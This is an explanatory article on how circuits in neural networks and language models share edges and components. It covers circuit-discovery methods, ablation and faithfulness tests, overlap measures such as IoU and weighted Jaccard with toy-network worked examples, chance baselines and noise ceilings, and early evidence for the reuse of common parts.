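# How computations share connections inside neural networks, and how to measure the separation of circuits

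## Circuits, edges and what it means for two computations to share them

Distinct computations in a neural network are entangled when they depend on the same parts of the network. A language model uses one set of weights (the numbers that training adjusts) to add numbers, close quotation marks and write verse, and ordinary training does not reserve separate weights for each task. Entanglement matters most to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out the algorithms inside trained networks. Researchers in this field usually choose one behaviour, look for the part of the network responsible for it, and explain that part. If the same part also contributes to many other behaviours, the explanation may be incomplete, and trying to repair or remove the chosen behaviour may damage others.

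### The network as a graph

A small network might have three inputs, four neurons in a single hidden layer, and two outputs, one for "cat" and one for "car". Each hidden neuron multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that turns negative sums into zero. Each output then takes a weighted sum of the four hidden neurons. The network's computational graph has a node for each input, hidden neuron and output, and an edge for each weight, which makes 3 × 4 + 4 × 2 = 20 edges.

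Training might leave two hidden neurons connected only to "cat" and the other two only to "car". The graph would then split into two halves of eight edges each, with the remaining four weights at zero, and one could study either half without the other. Or training might connect every hidden neuron to both outputs, and all twelve first-layer edges would then serve both. The second case is plausible. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. It also points out that if a neuron with five such meanings feeds another neuron with five, the one connection between them is effectively 25 connections.

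InceptionV1 also shows that an edge can be more than one number. The network slides each neuron's pattern across the image, so a grid of weights links a neuron to one in the next layer. The grid is five by five for the curve detectors, and the researchers treat it as a single connection.

A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, needs a different drawing. It processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between token positions, and an MLP block, a small network much like the one above that works on each position separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the path between these components as a residual stream, a running sum at each token position to which every component adds its output. Researchers say a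 component "reads" the stream when it multiplies the current sum by its input weights, and "writes" to the stream when it adds its result.

Because the stream is a sum, the input to any component splits exactly into the contributions of everything before it. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives the rule that the graph should have one edge from a to f and another from b to f wherever a component computes f(a + b). Under this rule, a head in the first layer has an edge to the MLP block of the last layer, although no stored weight joins the two. Elhage's team called such links "virtual weights" because they are the product of the earlier component's output matrix and the later component's input matrix.

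*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, the model most often used in circuit studies. The model has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block. The count can be reproduced by giving each head three separate inputs, as *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) does: a query and a key, which determine the positions the head draws on, and a value, which determines what it moves. Every head then receives three edges from the token embedding and three from each component in earlier layers (31,320 in all). Every MLP block receives one edge from each of these sources and one from each head in its own layer (1,014), and the output receives one from the embedding and from every component (157). With a single input per head, the same network would have 11,611 edges.

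In this coarse graph, all edges that leave a head pass through the same output matrix, so two circuits can use entirely different edges and still rely on the same weights. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by working at the finest level, where an edge is one nonzero weight and a node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a single read from or write to a channel of the stream. The simplest MLP circuit at this level, one neuron that reads one channel and writes one channel, has three nodes and two edges. A figure for sharing means little without its unit, because the number of components depends on the level. Across the models in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026), the number of heads and MLP blocks ranges from 234 to 1,188, while the number of MLP neurons ranges from 229,376 to 350,208.

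### How researchers find a circuit

Olah and colleagues used "circuit" for a set of features and the weighted edges between them, where a feature is a property of the input that a neuron or combination of neurons responds to. In work on transformers, the word usually means the smallest subgraph that can replace the whole model on a chosen task. Hanna and colleagues define a task by pairs of prompts and a metric. In their verb-agreement task, the clean prompt is "The keys on the cabinet", after which the model should predict a plural verb. The corrupted prompt, "The key on the cabinet", differs only in having a singular subject. The metric is the probability of verbs that agree with the clean subject minus the probability of verbs that do not.

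The most direct search removes edges one at a time and measures the effect on the model's predictions. ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), by Conmy and colleagues, starts at the output and works back towards the input. At each node, it replaces the signal on one incoming edge with the signal from the corrupted prompt, reruns the model and compares the predictions with those of the intact model. If the divergence grows by less than a threshold τ, ACDC removes the edge permanently; otherwise it restores the edge. On a task in which GPT-2 small must complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. The result depends on τ and, in at least one case, on the order in which the algorithm tried the edges. ACDC is also slow because it runs the model once for each edge, and CodeLlama-13B, a model with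 13 billion parameters, has 3.88 million edges.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces the reruns with an estimate. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, multiplied the change that corruption would make to an edge's signal by the slope of the loss. For an edge from u to v:

score(u → v) = (z′ − z) · ∇L

Here z and z′ are the outputs of u on the clean and the corrupted prompt, L is the loss (a number that rises as performance on the task falls), and ∇L is its gradient at the input of v. Scoring every edge takes only two forward passes and one backward pass, and the edges with the largest absolute scores form the circuit. The scores are rough estimates. On a task of completing Python documentation, they explained about a quarter of the variance in the measured effects (R² = 0.27). Even so, EAP recovered circuits that researchers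 had found by hand better than ACDC did on two of three tasks.

If the slope of the loss is zero at the clean input, EAP rates an edge as unimportant even if replacing the edge's whole signal would change the answer. To avoid this, Hanna and colleagues average the slope over several points (five in their experiments) on the line between the corrupted and the clean input. They call this variant EAP with integrated gradients, or EAP-IG.

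EAP scores each edge regardless of which others are present, and ACDC considers edges one after another. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) optimise all the edges together in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*. Their method, Edge Pruning, gives every edge a mask value m between 0 and 1 and feeds the receiving component the mixture m·y + (1 − m)·y′ of the clean signal y and the corrupted signal y′. Training adjusts the masks, but not the model's weights, to preserve the model's predictions while removing as many edges as possible. Rounding each mask to 0 or 1 yields the circuit. When the task was to predict the right name across 30 sentence templates, Edge Pruning matched the next-best method with 2.65 times fewer edges.

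### Removing a part and testing what is left

Ablating an edge or node means removing it, and every method requires a rule for what replaces its signal. Zero ablation replaces the signal with zero, mean ablation with its average over some dataset, and interchange ablation with its value on another input, usually the corrupted prompt.

The choice of ablation method can decide the result. In *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, a post for the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars Program, Niels and Iván consider a part of a network whose output is the same nonzero value on every prompt of a task. A circuit that leaves this part out will probably fail under zero ablation, because later components lose a constant they depend on. Under interchange ablation it will look excellent, because the replacement is identical to the original. Many researchers prefer interchange ablation because zeros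 can push a network into states it never reaches in normal use, but it doesn't always work better. On tiny transformers that implement known programs, ACDC did badly with corrupted signals and recovered the known circuit perfectly with zeros.

Faithfulness measures how closely a circuit reproduces the full network's behaviour when everything outside it is ablated. Hanna's group score it as (m − b′)/(b − b′), where m is the circuit's performance, b the full model's performance on clean prompts and b′ its performance on corrupted ones. For example, if the verb-agreement metric is 0.8 for the full model on clean prompts, −0.6 for the full model on corrupted ones and 0.6 for the circuit alone, the circuit's faithfulness is 1.2/1.4, or about 0.86. This is just over the 0.85 the group aimed for with 1–2% of the edges.

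A faithful circuit is sufficient, meaning it can do the task with the rest of the network ablated. A circuit is necessary if performance collapses when it is ablated and the rest of the network is left running. Since removing almost anything does some harm, Li and Subramani subtract the harm caused by removing a random set of components of the same size and type. Neither property implies the other. For example, if two nodes can each do the same job and one takes over when the other fails, a circuit containing only one of them is sufficient, but ablating that node in the full network changes nothing.

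### Two ways for computations to be entangled

Structural overlap is the degree to which two circuits share edges or nodes. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) compared two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, naming the person who receives a gift and giving the colour of an object from a list. Among the most important 2% of attention heads for each task, they found that 25 of 32 (78%) served both.

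Functional interference is the degree to which changing or running one computation disturbs another. *Selective Neuron Amplification in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that multiplying the activity of 15 arithmetic neurons in layer 8 by 2.5 reduced the fluency of the model's poetry by 8 to 12 percentage points. The same kind of intervention on poetry neurons in layer 21 had no meaningful effect on arithmetic. A 2.5-fold boost is a crude disturbance, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to the effect in ordinary use. The asymmetry is more informative. Changes in layer 8 travel through the residual stream to every later layer, whereas the arithmetic is already complete by layer 21.

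Circuits can interfere with each other without sharing any components. The arithmetic and poetry neurons sit in different layers and have no member in common, yet one set disturbed the other's task. Interference can also be one-way, whereas sharing is symmetric. A shared component can also play a different role in each circuit. When a head serves a different task, the facts it responds to may change, as may the effect of its output on later components. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) separates these two changes. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) makes a similar point about single weights, which can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each.

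The vocabulary is unsettled. Merullo's team use "overlap" for what two tasks have in common, but Hanna's and Bhaskar's groups also use it for agreement between an automatically found circuit and a hand-found one for the same task, where a high value usually counts as success. "Reuse" usually refers to parts that recur across tasks, but Li and Subramani use it for parts that recur across examples of one task. They use "specificity" for how much more a task suffers from losing its own circuit than from losing another task's. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, call groups of neurons "enmeshed" when much of the weight runs between groups, regardless of the task. In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026), "functional overlap" means how well one task's circuit supports another task.

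These terms are unrelated to quantum entanglement. Wang, Paul and Fu (2026), in *Entangling power of neural networks*, use "entanglement" in its physical sense, for the correlations between two parts of a quantum system that a network can represent.

Researchers disagree about why computations share connections and what that implies. Merullo and colleagues treat sharing as reuse, in which one general-purpose part serves many tasks. On the compression view, which Olah and colleagues sketched, a network represents more features than it has neurons (superposition), so unrelated computations have to share connections. Gao's and Golechha's groups think ordinary training produces sharing and a different kind of training can reduce it. Chen and colleagues reject the assumption that each task has a single circuit whose overlap with others can be measured, because they find that many nearly disjoint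 circuits can carry out the same task.

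## How to measure the sharing of edges

Much of this disagreement depends on how researchers count sharing, because different measures can give very different figures for the same two circuits. A network with four inputs (x1 to x4), four hidden units (h1 to h4) and two outputs (yA and yB) is small enough to work each measure out by hand. It has 16 possible edges from inputs to hidden units and 8 from hidden units to outputs. Suppose a search finds one circuit for task A and one for task B:

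- Circuit A: x1→h1, x2→h1, x2→h2, h1→yA, h2→yA
- Circuit B: x2→h2, x3→h2, x3→h3, h2→yB, h3→yB

Both contain x2→h2, and they have no other edge in common.

### Overlap between two circuits

The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), or the Jaccard index:

IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The bars stand for the number of edges in a set. The circuits share one edge and contain nine distinct edges in total, so the IoU is 1/9, or about 0.11. Identical circuits score 1 and disjoint circuits score 0.

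Four of the nine edges lead to an output. The circuits can't share these, because A must end at yA and B at yB. Even if both tasks used the same three input edges, the IoU would only be 3/7. Counting only the edges from inputs to hidden units gives 1/5, which describes more fairly how much the two tasks mix.

Circuits for different tasks can separate near the end of a language model, even though the model has one output for all its tasks. Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, traced circuits in five language models that graded texts either on a scale from 1 to 5 or with a label such as yes or no. They computed a separate IoU for each layer, counting an edge both in the layer where it starts and in the layer where it ends. They compared the circuit for rating the similarity of two sentences with the circuit for labelling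 the same sentences as similar or not. In the middle layers, these two circuits overlapped about as much as the circuits for rating quite different kinds of text. In the last layers, they overlapped less than any of the other pairs. A single IoU for the whole network would not show this difference between layers.

IoU also falls when circuits differ in size. Circuits of 53 and 245 edges cannot score above 53/245 (0.22), even if the larger one contains the whole of the smaller. Intersection over minimum (IoM) avoids this by dividing by the size of the smaller circuit:

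IoM = |A ∩ B| / min(|A|, |B|)

In the toy network, this is 1/5 over all edges. The sizes 53 and 245 come from *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025), which looked for the circuits that the small language model Qwen-2.5-1.5B uses to detect two kinds of mistake in a word problem: a wrong sum ("5 + 8 = 16") and a wrong final answer after a correct sum. The two circuits share 49 edges, which gives an IoM of 0.92 and an IoU of 0.20. The larger circuit contains nearly all of the smaller one, along with 196 other edges. The circuits differ in size partly because the researchers used different thresholds to select edges. They found a circuit for each of eight prompt templates, then kept the edges that appeared in at least five of the eight for wrong sums, but only those that appeared in all eight for wrong answers.

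When two circuits have the same number of edges, IoM equals 2·IoU/(1 + IoU), so it adds no information beyond IoU. When one circuit is tiny, IoM can be high even if the circuits share very few edges. For example, if the search for B had returned only the edge x2→h2, which is also in A, the IoM of A and B would be 1.

Researchers can apply the same formulas to nodes. Circuit A uses the hidden units h1 and h2, and circuit B uses h2 and h3, so their node IoU is 1/3, three times the edge figure. Circuits that share an edge also share the two nodes it connects, but they can share a node without sharing any edge. If B reached h2 only through x3, the edge IoU would drop to zero and the node IoU would stay at 1/3. The unit h2 would still add A's signal from x2 to B's signal from x3 and pass the result to both outputs, so the two computations could still disturb each other in a way that edge overlap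 doesn't measure.

Node overlap, by contrast, can overstate sharing, because a large node can serve two circuits in unrelated ways. In Gemma-3-12B, a Google model with 12 billion parameters, Feldhus and colleagues found node IoUs between 49% and 62% for three pairs of grading tasks, but edge IoUs between 16% and 42% across six pairs. The tasks' circuits therefore used many of the same heads and MLP blocks but connected them differently.

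### Weighting the edges

Each of these measures treats an edge as either in a circuit or out of it, although most searches give every edge a score. Suppose the scores for the edges from inputs to hidden units are as follows:

| Edge | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|
| x1→h1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| x2→h1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| x2→h2 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| x3→h2 | 0 | 0.3 |
| x3→h3 | 0 | 0.1 |

Weighted Jaccard takes the smaller of the two scores on each edge, adds these up, and divides by the sum of the larger ones:

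J = Σ min(a, b) / Σ max(a, b)

The result is 0.1/1.9, or about 0.05, compared with 0.2 for the unweighted IoU on the same edges. It is lower because the one shared edge matters a lot to B and very little to A.

The scores need a common scale. If two tasks relied on the same edges in the same proportions, but one task's scores were ten times larger, J would be 0.1 instead of 1. Dividing each task's scores by their total fixes this. Signs are harder to handle. Most searches rank edges by the absolute value of the score, so an edge that helps one task and hinders the other counts as shared.

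One can also weight edges by the network's own weights, as He, Jenne and colleagues (2026) do in *MINAR*. They trained a graph neural network, which takes a set of linked points as its input, to carry out seven algorithms, such as finding shortest paths. A weight is the same whichever task the network is doing, so the smaller and larger values are equal on every shared edge. The measure therefore becomes the total absolute weight of the shared edges divided by the total absolute weight of all edges in either circuit. If x2→h2 had a weight of 2 and the other four edges had weights of 0.5, this version would give 2/4 = 0.5, nearly ten times the score-based figure. It measures how much connection strength the circuits share, but not how much either task relies on it.

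Choosing the edges by weight is even worse, because a ranking by weight alone is the same for every task. All the circuits are then identical, and every overlap is 1. When searching for circuits, He and colleagues included this method as a baseline, but they left it out when they compared tasks.

### Removing one task's circuit and testing another

An overlap figure does not show which edges matter for the tasks, so a natural next step is to divide the two circuits into a shared core (A ∩ B), the edges only in A, and the edges only in B. For the toy network's input edges, the core is x2→h2, the A-only edges are x1→h1 and x2→h1, and the B-only edges are x3→h2 and x3→h3. Li and Subramani ablate each set separately, at the level of heads and MLP blocks, and measure accuracy on A and on the other tasks. If the A-only set contains the computation specific to A, ablating it should lower accuracy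 on A but not on the other tasks. The control is again a random set of the same size and type.

The contents of the core depend heavily on where the researcher cuts off the ranking of edges. Feldhus and colleagues defined a core as whatever the rating and labelling circuits for the same texts have in common. For grammar judgments in Gemma-3-12B, the core grew from 28 components when each circuit had 50 edges to 177 when each had 1,000. They also report that each smaller core lay entirely within the larger ones, which they take as a sign of stability. I would not count this as evidence, since lowering the cut-off on a fixed ranking can only add edges. A better sign is that the same three attention heads belonged to the core at every cut-off on all three tasks they checked.

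Ablating the sets one at a time can also hide redundancy, because if the core and the A-only set can each perform the task alone, both will look unnecessary.

Cross-task ablation removes a whole circuit and records the damage to a task that may or may not be its own. Write Δ(A, B) for the accuracy that task A loses when circuit B is gone:

Δ(A, B) = accuracy on A with the network intact − accuracy on A without circuit B

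The specificity gap compares the damage from a task's own circuit with the average damage from the others:

gap(A) = Δ(A, A) − average of Δ(A, B) over all other tasks B

For the toy network, we can treat each score as the share of performance lost when that edge is removed, and assume that these losses add up. Task A loses 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 1.0 when A's input edges are removed and 0.1 when B's are removed, so its gap is 0.9. Task B loses 1.0 when B's input edges are removed and 0.6 when A's are removed, so its gap is 0.4. IoU, IoM and weighted Jaccard are symmetric, so they cannot show that B depends on A's circuit much more than A depends on B's.

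The gap also depends on the unit of ablation. Removing A's hidden units, h1 and h2, instead of its edges makes B lose x3→h2 as well as x2→h2. B's loss then rises from 0.6 to 0.9, and the gap shrinks to 0.1. Ablating large parts can therefore make circuits look less specific than their edges are. Consistent with this, Li and Subramani measured gaps ranging from under one point for heads and MLP blocks to almost 30 points for single neurons.

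A gap near zero can have causes other than a shared mechanism. The task's own circuit may be unimportant, so removing it does not reduce accuracy, or both ablations may reduce accuracy to its minimum. Averaging over the other tasks can also hide one that is closely related to this one.

A drop in accuracy after ablation is hard to interpret without a random control. When Feldhus and colleagues ablated the core of the grading circuits in Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on a set of clinical-knowledge questions fell from 78% to 48%. Ablating a random set of equally many heads and MLP blocks lowered it further, to about 20%. Most of the 30-point drop may therefore reflect the network's fragility rather than entanglement between grading and medical knowledge.

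### Running one task's circuit on another task

Cross-task faithfulness reverses the test: keep circuit A, ablate everything else, and see how well the remainder does task B. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, tried this on a transformer with 58 million parameters that they had trained on ten ways of editing a string of symbols, such as copying it, reversing it or swapping its first and last symbols. They score faithfulness as

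F = 1 − JSD(p, q)

where p and q are the probabilities that the circuit and the full network give to each possible next symbol. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. To compute it, one takes the average m of the two distributions and measures how far each lies from m:

JSD(p, q) = [D(p‖m) + D(q‖m)] / (2 log 2)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Dividing by 2 log 2 makes the JSD range from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

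The copy circuit scored 0.64 on the swap task, mostly because the two tasks have similar answers. For a five-symbol string, copying and swapping give the same symbol in three of the five places. When Mondorf and colleagues counted only the places where the correct outputs differ, the score fell to 0.01 because the circuit was still copying. Any cross-task faithfulness score should be checked for this kind of overlap.

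Like cross-task ablation, the measure can be asymmetric. The circuit for repeating a string twice reached 90% accuracy on plain copying, but the copy circuit could not do the repeat task. The measure also does not closely track structural overlap. The circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting had some of the highest node IoUs (0.36 to 0.42, compared with 0.20 to 0.30 for most pairs), but they did worse on other tasks than circuits with less overlap.

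The values that replace ablated nodes can also affect the result. Mondorf and colleagues set each ablated neuron to its average on the circuit's own task, and kept those values when they tested the circuit on a different task. When they tested the copy circuit on the swap task, the rest of the network was therefore fixed at its average values for copying. Some of the circuit's failure may come from those values rather than from the neurons it lacks.

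One can also run the shared edges alone. Bertolazzi and colleagues did this with their 49 shared edges and measured a faithfulness of 79% on wrong sums and 83% on wrong final answers. This result is stronger than the IoM of 0.92 because it shows that the shared edges account for most of the model's performance on both tasks.

In the toy network, keeping only A's input edges preserves 0.6 of B's performance, and removing only those edges loses the same 0.6. The two tests agree because the losses from removing edges are additive. In a network with backup routes, the tests can give different results, just as a condition can be sufficient without being necessary.

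### Measures of the whole graph

It is also possible to leave tasks out altogether. Whole-graph measures start from a division of the network's nodes into groups and ask how much of the connection lies within groups. The best known is modularity, which the physicist Mark Newman developed for networks of all kinds:

Q = Σ [L/m − (d/2m)²]

The sum runs over the groups. L is the number of edges inside a group, m is the number of edges in the whole graph, and d is the number of edge ends attached to the group's nodes. The first term is the share of edges inside the group. The second is the share expected there if every edge were cut in half and the ends rejoined at random.

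The nine edges of the two toy circuits have 18 ends. If one group contains x1, x2, h1, h2 and yA, and the other contains x3, h3 and yB, seven of the nine edges lie inside a group. The groups have 12 and 6 ends, so Q = 7/9 − (12/18)² − (6/18)² = 0.22. Moving h2 to the second group still leaves seven edges inside, but the groups now have 8 and 10 ends, and Q rises to 0.27. The more even division scores higher because fewer edges would fall inside its groups by chance.

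Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, prefer a measure built for weighted connections:

C = (sum of squared weights inside groups) / (sum of all squared weights)

For k groups of equal size, C is about 1/k in a random network. Suppose the five input edges of the toy circuits have equal weights and the nodes are divided into the groups {x1, x2, h1, h2} and {x3, x4, h3, h4}. Only x3→h2 crosses between the groups, so C = 4/5, compared with a chance level of 1/2. Doubling the weight of that edge quadruples its square and lowers C to 4/8, the chance level. Because the weights are squared, a single strong connection between groups lowers C sharply. C also changes smoothly with the weights, so it can be used as a training target.

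In an image classifier, Golechha and colleagues found that two groups contained 60% of the squared weight, barely above the 50% for a random network. Even that difference is hard to interpret, because the figure of 1/k applies to a division made without looking at the weights. They used an algorithm that looks for strongly connected groups, and such an algorithm would find some structure even in random weights. It might also miss the best division, because there are too many to try them all.

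Neither measure depends on which edges each task uses. In the first division of the toy network, x2→h2 counts towards separation because it lies inside a group, even though it is the only edge that both tasks use. A network could score close to 1 and still run every task through the same group.

### How much overlap to expect by chance

Two circuits chosen at random will usually have something in common. If each is a random selection from the same N candidate edges, the expected number of shared edges is

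|A| · |B| / N

The toy circuits A and B each have three of the 16 input edges, so by chance they would share 3 × 3/16 = 9/16 of an edge on average. Of the 560 ways to choose B's three edges, 286 avoid all of A's, so about 49% of random pairs share at least one edge. The average IoU of random pairs is 0.12. The observed IoU of 0.20 is higher, but one shared edge in a network this small isn't evidence of more sharing than chance would produce.

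The number of edges two circuits are expected to share by chance depends on which edges count as candidates. If x4 and h4 play no part in either task, only nine edges are left, and the expected number of shared edges rises to 9/9 = 1, the same number the search found. In large graphs, the IoU expected by chance is much lower. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so two random circuits of 300 edges each would share about three, for an IoU of 0.005. Feldhus and colleagues estimated the chance level by drawing 500 random sets of 200 edges from the edges their search had scored. In 99% of draws, the IoU stayed below 0.03 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.06 for Gemma-3-12B.

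Random circuits are a fair comparison only if they could have been real circuits. If each random circuit keeps three input edges and ends at the correct output, the expected number of shared edges is again 9/16, so the one edge that the real circuits share is nearly twice the chance level. Applying the formula to all 24 edges of the toy network instead allows a random "circuit A" to end at yB. This gives 5 × 5/24 = 1.04 expected shared edges, and the real circuits then seem to share slightly less than chance would produce.

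In transformers, ignoring layers usually has the opposite effect and makes circuits look related when they only sit at the same depth. If two 300-edge circuits in GPT-2 both fell within a band of layers containing 5,000 edges, they would share about 18 edges by chance, instead of about three if they could fall anywhere in the network. The random baseline that Feldhus and colleagues used for single layers has this weakness, because they drew edges evenly from the whole network and then sorted them by layer. The real circuits are concentrated in the middle and late layers, so the baseline is too low there, but probably not by enough to explain their result. They found overlaps of 24% to 49% between related grading tasks. For two 200-edge circuits to reach even 24% by chance, both would have to be drawn from the same pool of only about 520 edges.

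The type of component can matter as much as the layer. Li and Subramani found that MLP blocks are about 4% of the components in Llama-3.2-3B but up to 41% of a circuit. The model has 672 heads and 28 MLP blocks, so two random circuits of 70 components would share seven of them, for an IoU of about 0.05. But if each circuit had 25 MLP blocks and 45 heads, they would share about 25 components by chance, and the IoU would be 0.22. With a baseline that ignores component type, this overlap would look like four times the chance level, even though it only shows that both tasks use most of the MLP blocks.

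### The effect of circuit size

Larger circuits overlap more. If two random circuits each contain a fraction f of the graph, their expected IoU is about f/(2 − f) and their expected IoM is f:

| Share of the graph in each circuit | IoU by chance | IoM by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 30% | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.50 |

When two circuits differ in size, the IoM expected by chance equals the larger circuit's share of the graph. The largest circuit that Mondorf and colleagues found retains 39% of the network's neurons, so a smaller circuit scattered at random would have an expected IoM of 0.39 with it.

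Circuit size usually depends on the search settings as well as the network. In the toy example, keeping only the one or two top-scoring input edges for each task gives an IoU of zero, keeping three gives 1/5, and keeping all 16 gives 1. The search of Mondorf and colleagues uses a penalty on circuit size, λ, instead of a fixed cut-off. Lowering λ from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶ enlarged the copy circuit from 13% to 30% of the network and the repeat circuit from 20% to 65%. Faithfulness rose only slightly, from about 0.95 to 0.99 or more for both circuits, while the IoU expected by chance roughly tripled, from 0.09 to 0.26.

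They observe that operations on two strings, such as putting the second before the first, take up more of the network than most operations on one, and they suggest that harder tasks need more neurons. The same setting complicates this finding, because they used λ = 10⁻⁴ for all operations on one string and 10⁻⁵ for all operations on two. On the repeat task, lowering λ by this amount alone increased the circuit from 20% to 32% of the network.

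Researchers who combine circuits from many examples must choose a second cut-off. Li and Subramani find a circuit for each prompt and keep the parts that appear in at least a fraction P of these circuits. At P = 100%, circuits of single neurons are almost empty, so their overlap means very little, but circuits of heads and MLP blocks still contain some parts.

Giving every circuit the same number of edges removes the direct effect of size, but some tasks need far fewer edges than others. In Gemma-3-27B, Feldhus and colleagues restored nearly all of the signal for judging chatbot answers with five edges. A 200-edge circuit for that task contains 195 edges that add almost nothing, and its IoU with another circuit depends mostly on them. Bertolazzi and colleagues instead took the smallest circuit that reached a faithfulness of 99% to 101%. This avoids the extra edges, but their circuits ranged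 from 100 to 900 edges. Since neither choice is clearly right, it is safest to plot overlap against circuit size, with the chance level for each size on the same plot.

### How much overlap the method could detect

Even two circuits found for the same task will not match perfectly, because each search uses a limited number of examples. Researchers measure how closely they match by splitting the task's data in half, finding a circuit on each half and computing the overlap. This overlap is called the noise ceiling, and the overlap between circuits for different tasks can't be expected to exceed it by much.

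Suppose one half of task A's data gives the three input edges already listed, while the other half gives x4→h1 in place of x2→h2. This could easily happen, since x2→h2 has the lowest score of A's three edges. The two versions of A share two of four edges, so the ceiling is 0.5. It also turns out that the second version shares nothing at all with B. A convenient way to combine the two yardsticks is

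(observed − chance) / (ceiling − chance)

For the original circuits this is (0.20 − 0.12)/(0.50 − 0.12), or about 0.2.

Ceilings vary widely in practice. Feldhus and colleagues made ten random splits for each task and compared the top 100 edges. The average IoU was 76% for judging grammar in Qwen2.5-7B but 26% for judging chatbot answers in Gemma-3-12B. A cross-task IoU of 25% would therefore mean that two circuits are largely separate in the first case, but about as similar as the method can detect in the second.

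More data can raise the ceiling. For restaurant and shop reviews in Gemma-3-12B, it rose from 22% with 145 examples to 47% with 500. Each half contains only half the data, so the raw figure somewhat underestimates the ceiling for a circuit found on all the data. The usual remedy is the Spearman–Brown correction, which replaces r with 2r/(1 + r) and would turn 0.5 into 0.67. It is only a rough guide for overlaps between sets, because it was designed for correlations between test scores.

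A low ceiling on edge overlap doesn't necessarily mean that the whole circuit is unstable. In Gemma-3-27B, the circuits from the two halves of the grammar data had an edge IoU of only 34% but a node IoU of 65%. Feldhus and colleagues suspect that larger models have several equivalent routes between the same components, and that different halves of the data happen to yield different routes.

Splitting the data also leaves the wording of the prompt unchanged. When Feldhus and colleagues rephrased the instruction, the new circuits overlapped with the originals about as much as two halves of the data did. When they also renamed the labels in the prompt, for example from "Sentence:" to "Input:", the overlap fell by 10 to 25 points. In the worst case, the circuits for two wordings of the same task had an edge IoU of only 18%, no higher than that of circuits for different tasks. Two tasks could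 therefore look separate mainly because their templates differ.

The choice of search method can matter even more. When Feldhus and colleagues changed only the rule that passes importance backwards through the network, the edge IoU for the same pairs of tasks in Gemma-3-12B rose from 16–42% to 52–57%. Li and Subramani compared EAP-IG with a method that uses a similar rule. The circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an average node IoU of 0.23, lower than the average of 0.56 for the circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks.

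## The view that sharing is reuse of common parts

On the reuse view, training leads a neural network to use the same part for every task that needs the same sub-step, much as a programmer writes one sorting function and calls it wherever a list needs sorting. Circuits would then overlap because their tasks have sub-steps in common, and a table of overlaps would show how the model organises its skills. Merullo and colleagues explain that if a model handled each task differently, a full collection of its circuits would be no easier to understand than the model itself. If it instead builds many skills from a few general parts, what researchers learn from one task will carry over to others.

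The view implies more than a high overlap score. A part that belongs to two circuits should also do the same job in both.

### Early evidence

Merullo's team compared two tasks that look unrelated. In indirect object identification, the prompt mentions Matthew and Robert, then describes Robert giving a ring to someone, and the model should continue with "Matthew". In the coloured objects task, the prompt lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and the model should give the pencil's colour.

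GPT-2 Medium handles both tasks in three steps. Early attention heads detect the word that occurs twice ("Robert" or "pencil"). Heads in the middle layers then pass this on to later heads. In the gift task, three "inhibition" heads steer the later heads away from the repeated name, while in the colour task three "content gatherer" heads direct them towards the object the question is about. Finally, "mover" heads copy a word from the prompt into the prediction. The detecting and copying heads are mostly the same in both tasks. Apart from the inhibition heads and content gatherers, the only difference is a "negative mover" head in the gift circuit, which lowers the probability of the word it draws information from.

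The team reports a 78% overlap (25 of 32 heads), measured as intersection over union (IoU). Two random circuits of 28 and 29 heads, drawn from the model's 384, would share about two heads and have an IoU of about 4%.

For comparison, the team also traced circuits for completing a later year and for naming a country's capital. Only 17% to 25% of the components in these circuits also belonged to the gift or colour circuits. These figures exaggerate the contrast with the gift and colour tasks, because about half of the components in the two extra circuits are MLP blocks, and the search for the gift and colour circuits considered only heads, so no MLP block could count as common. Among heads alone, the overlap is 33% to 57%, still lower than the 89% between the gift and colour circuits (25 of the 28 heads in the smaller circuit). Four of the seven heads in the capitals circuit are mover heads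 also used in the gift and colour tasks, as expected under the reuse view if the model copies the capital's name into its answer.

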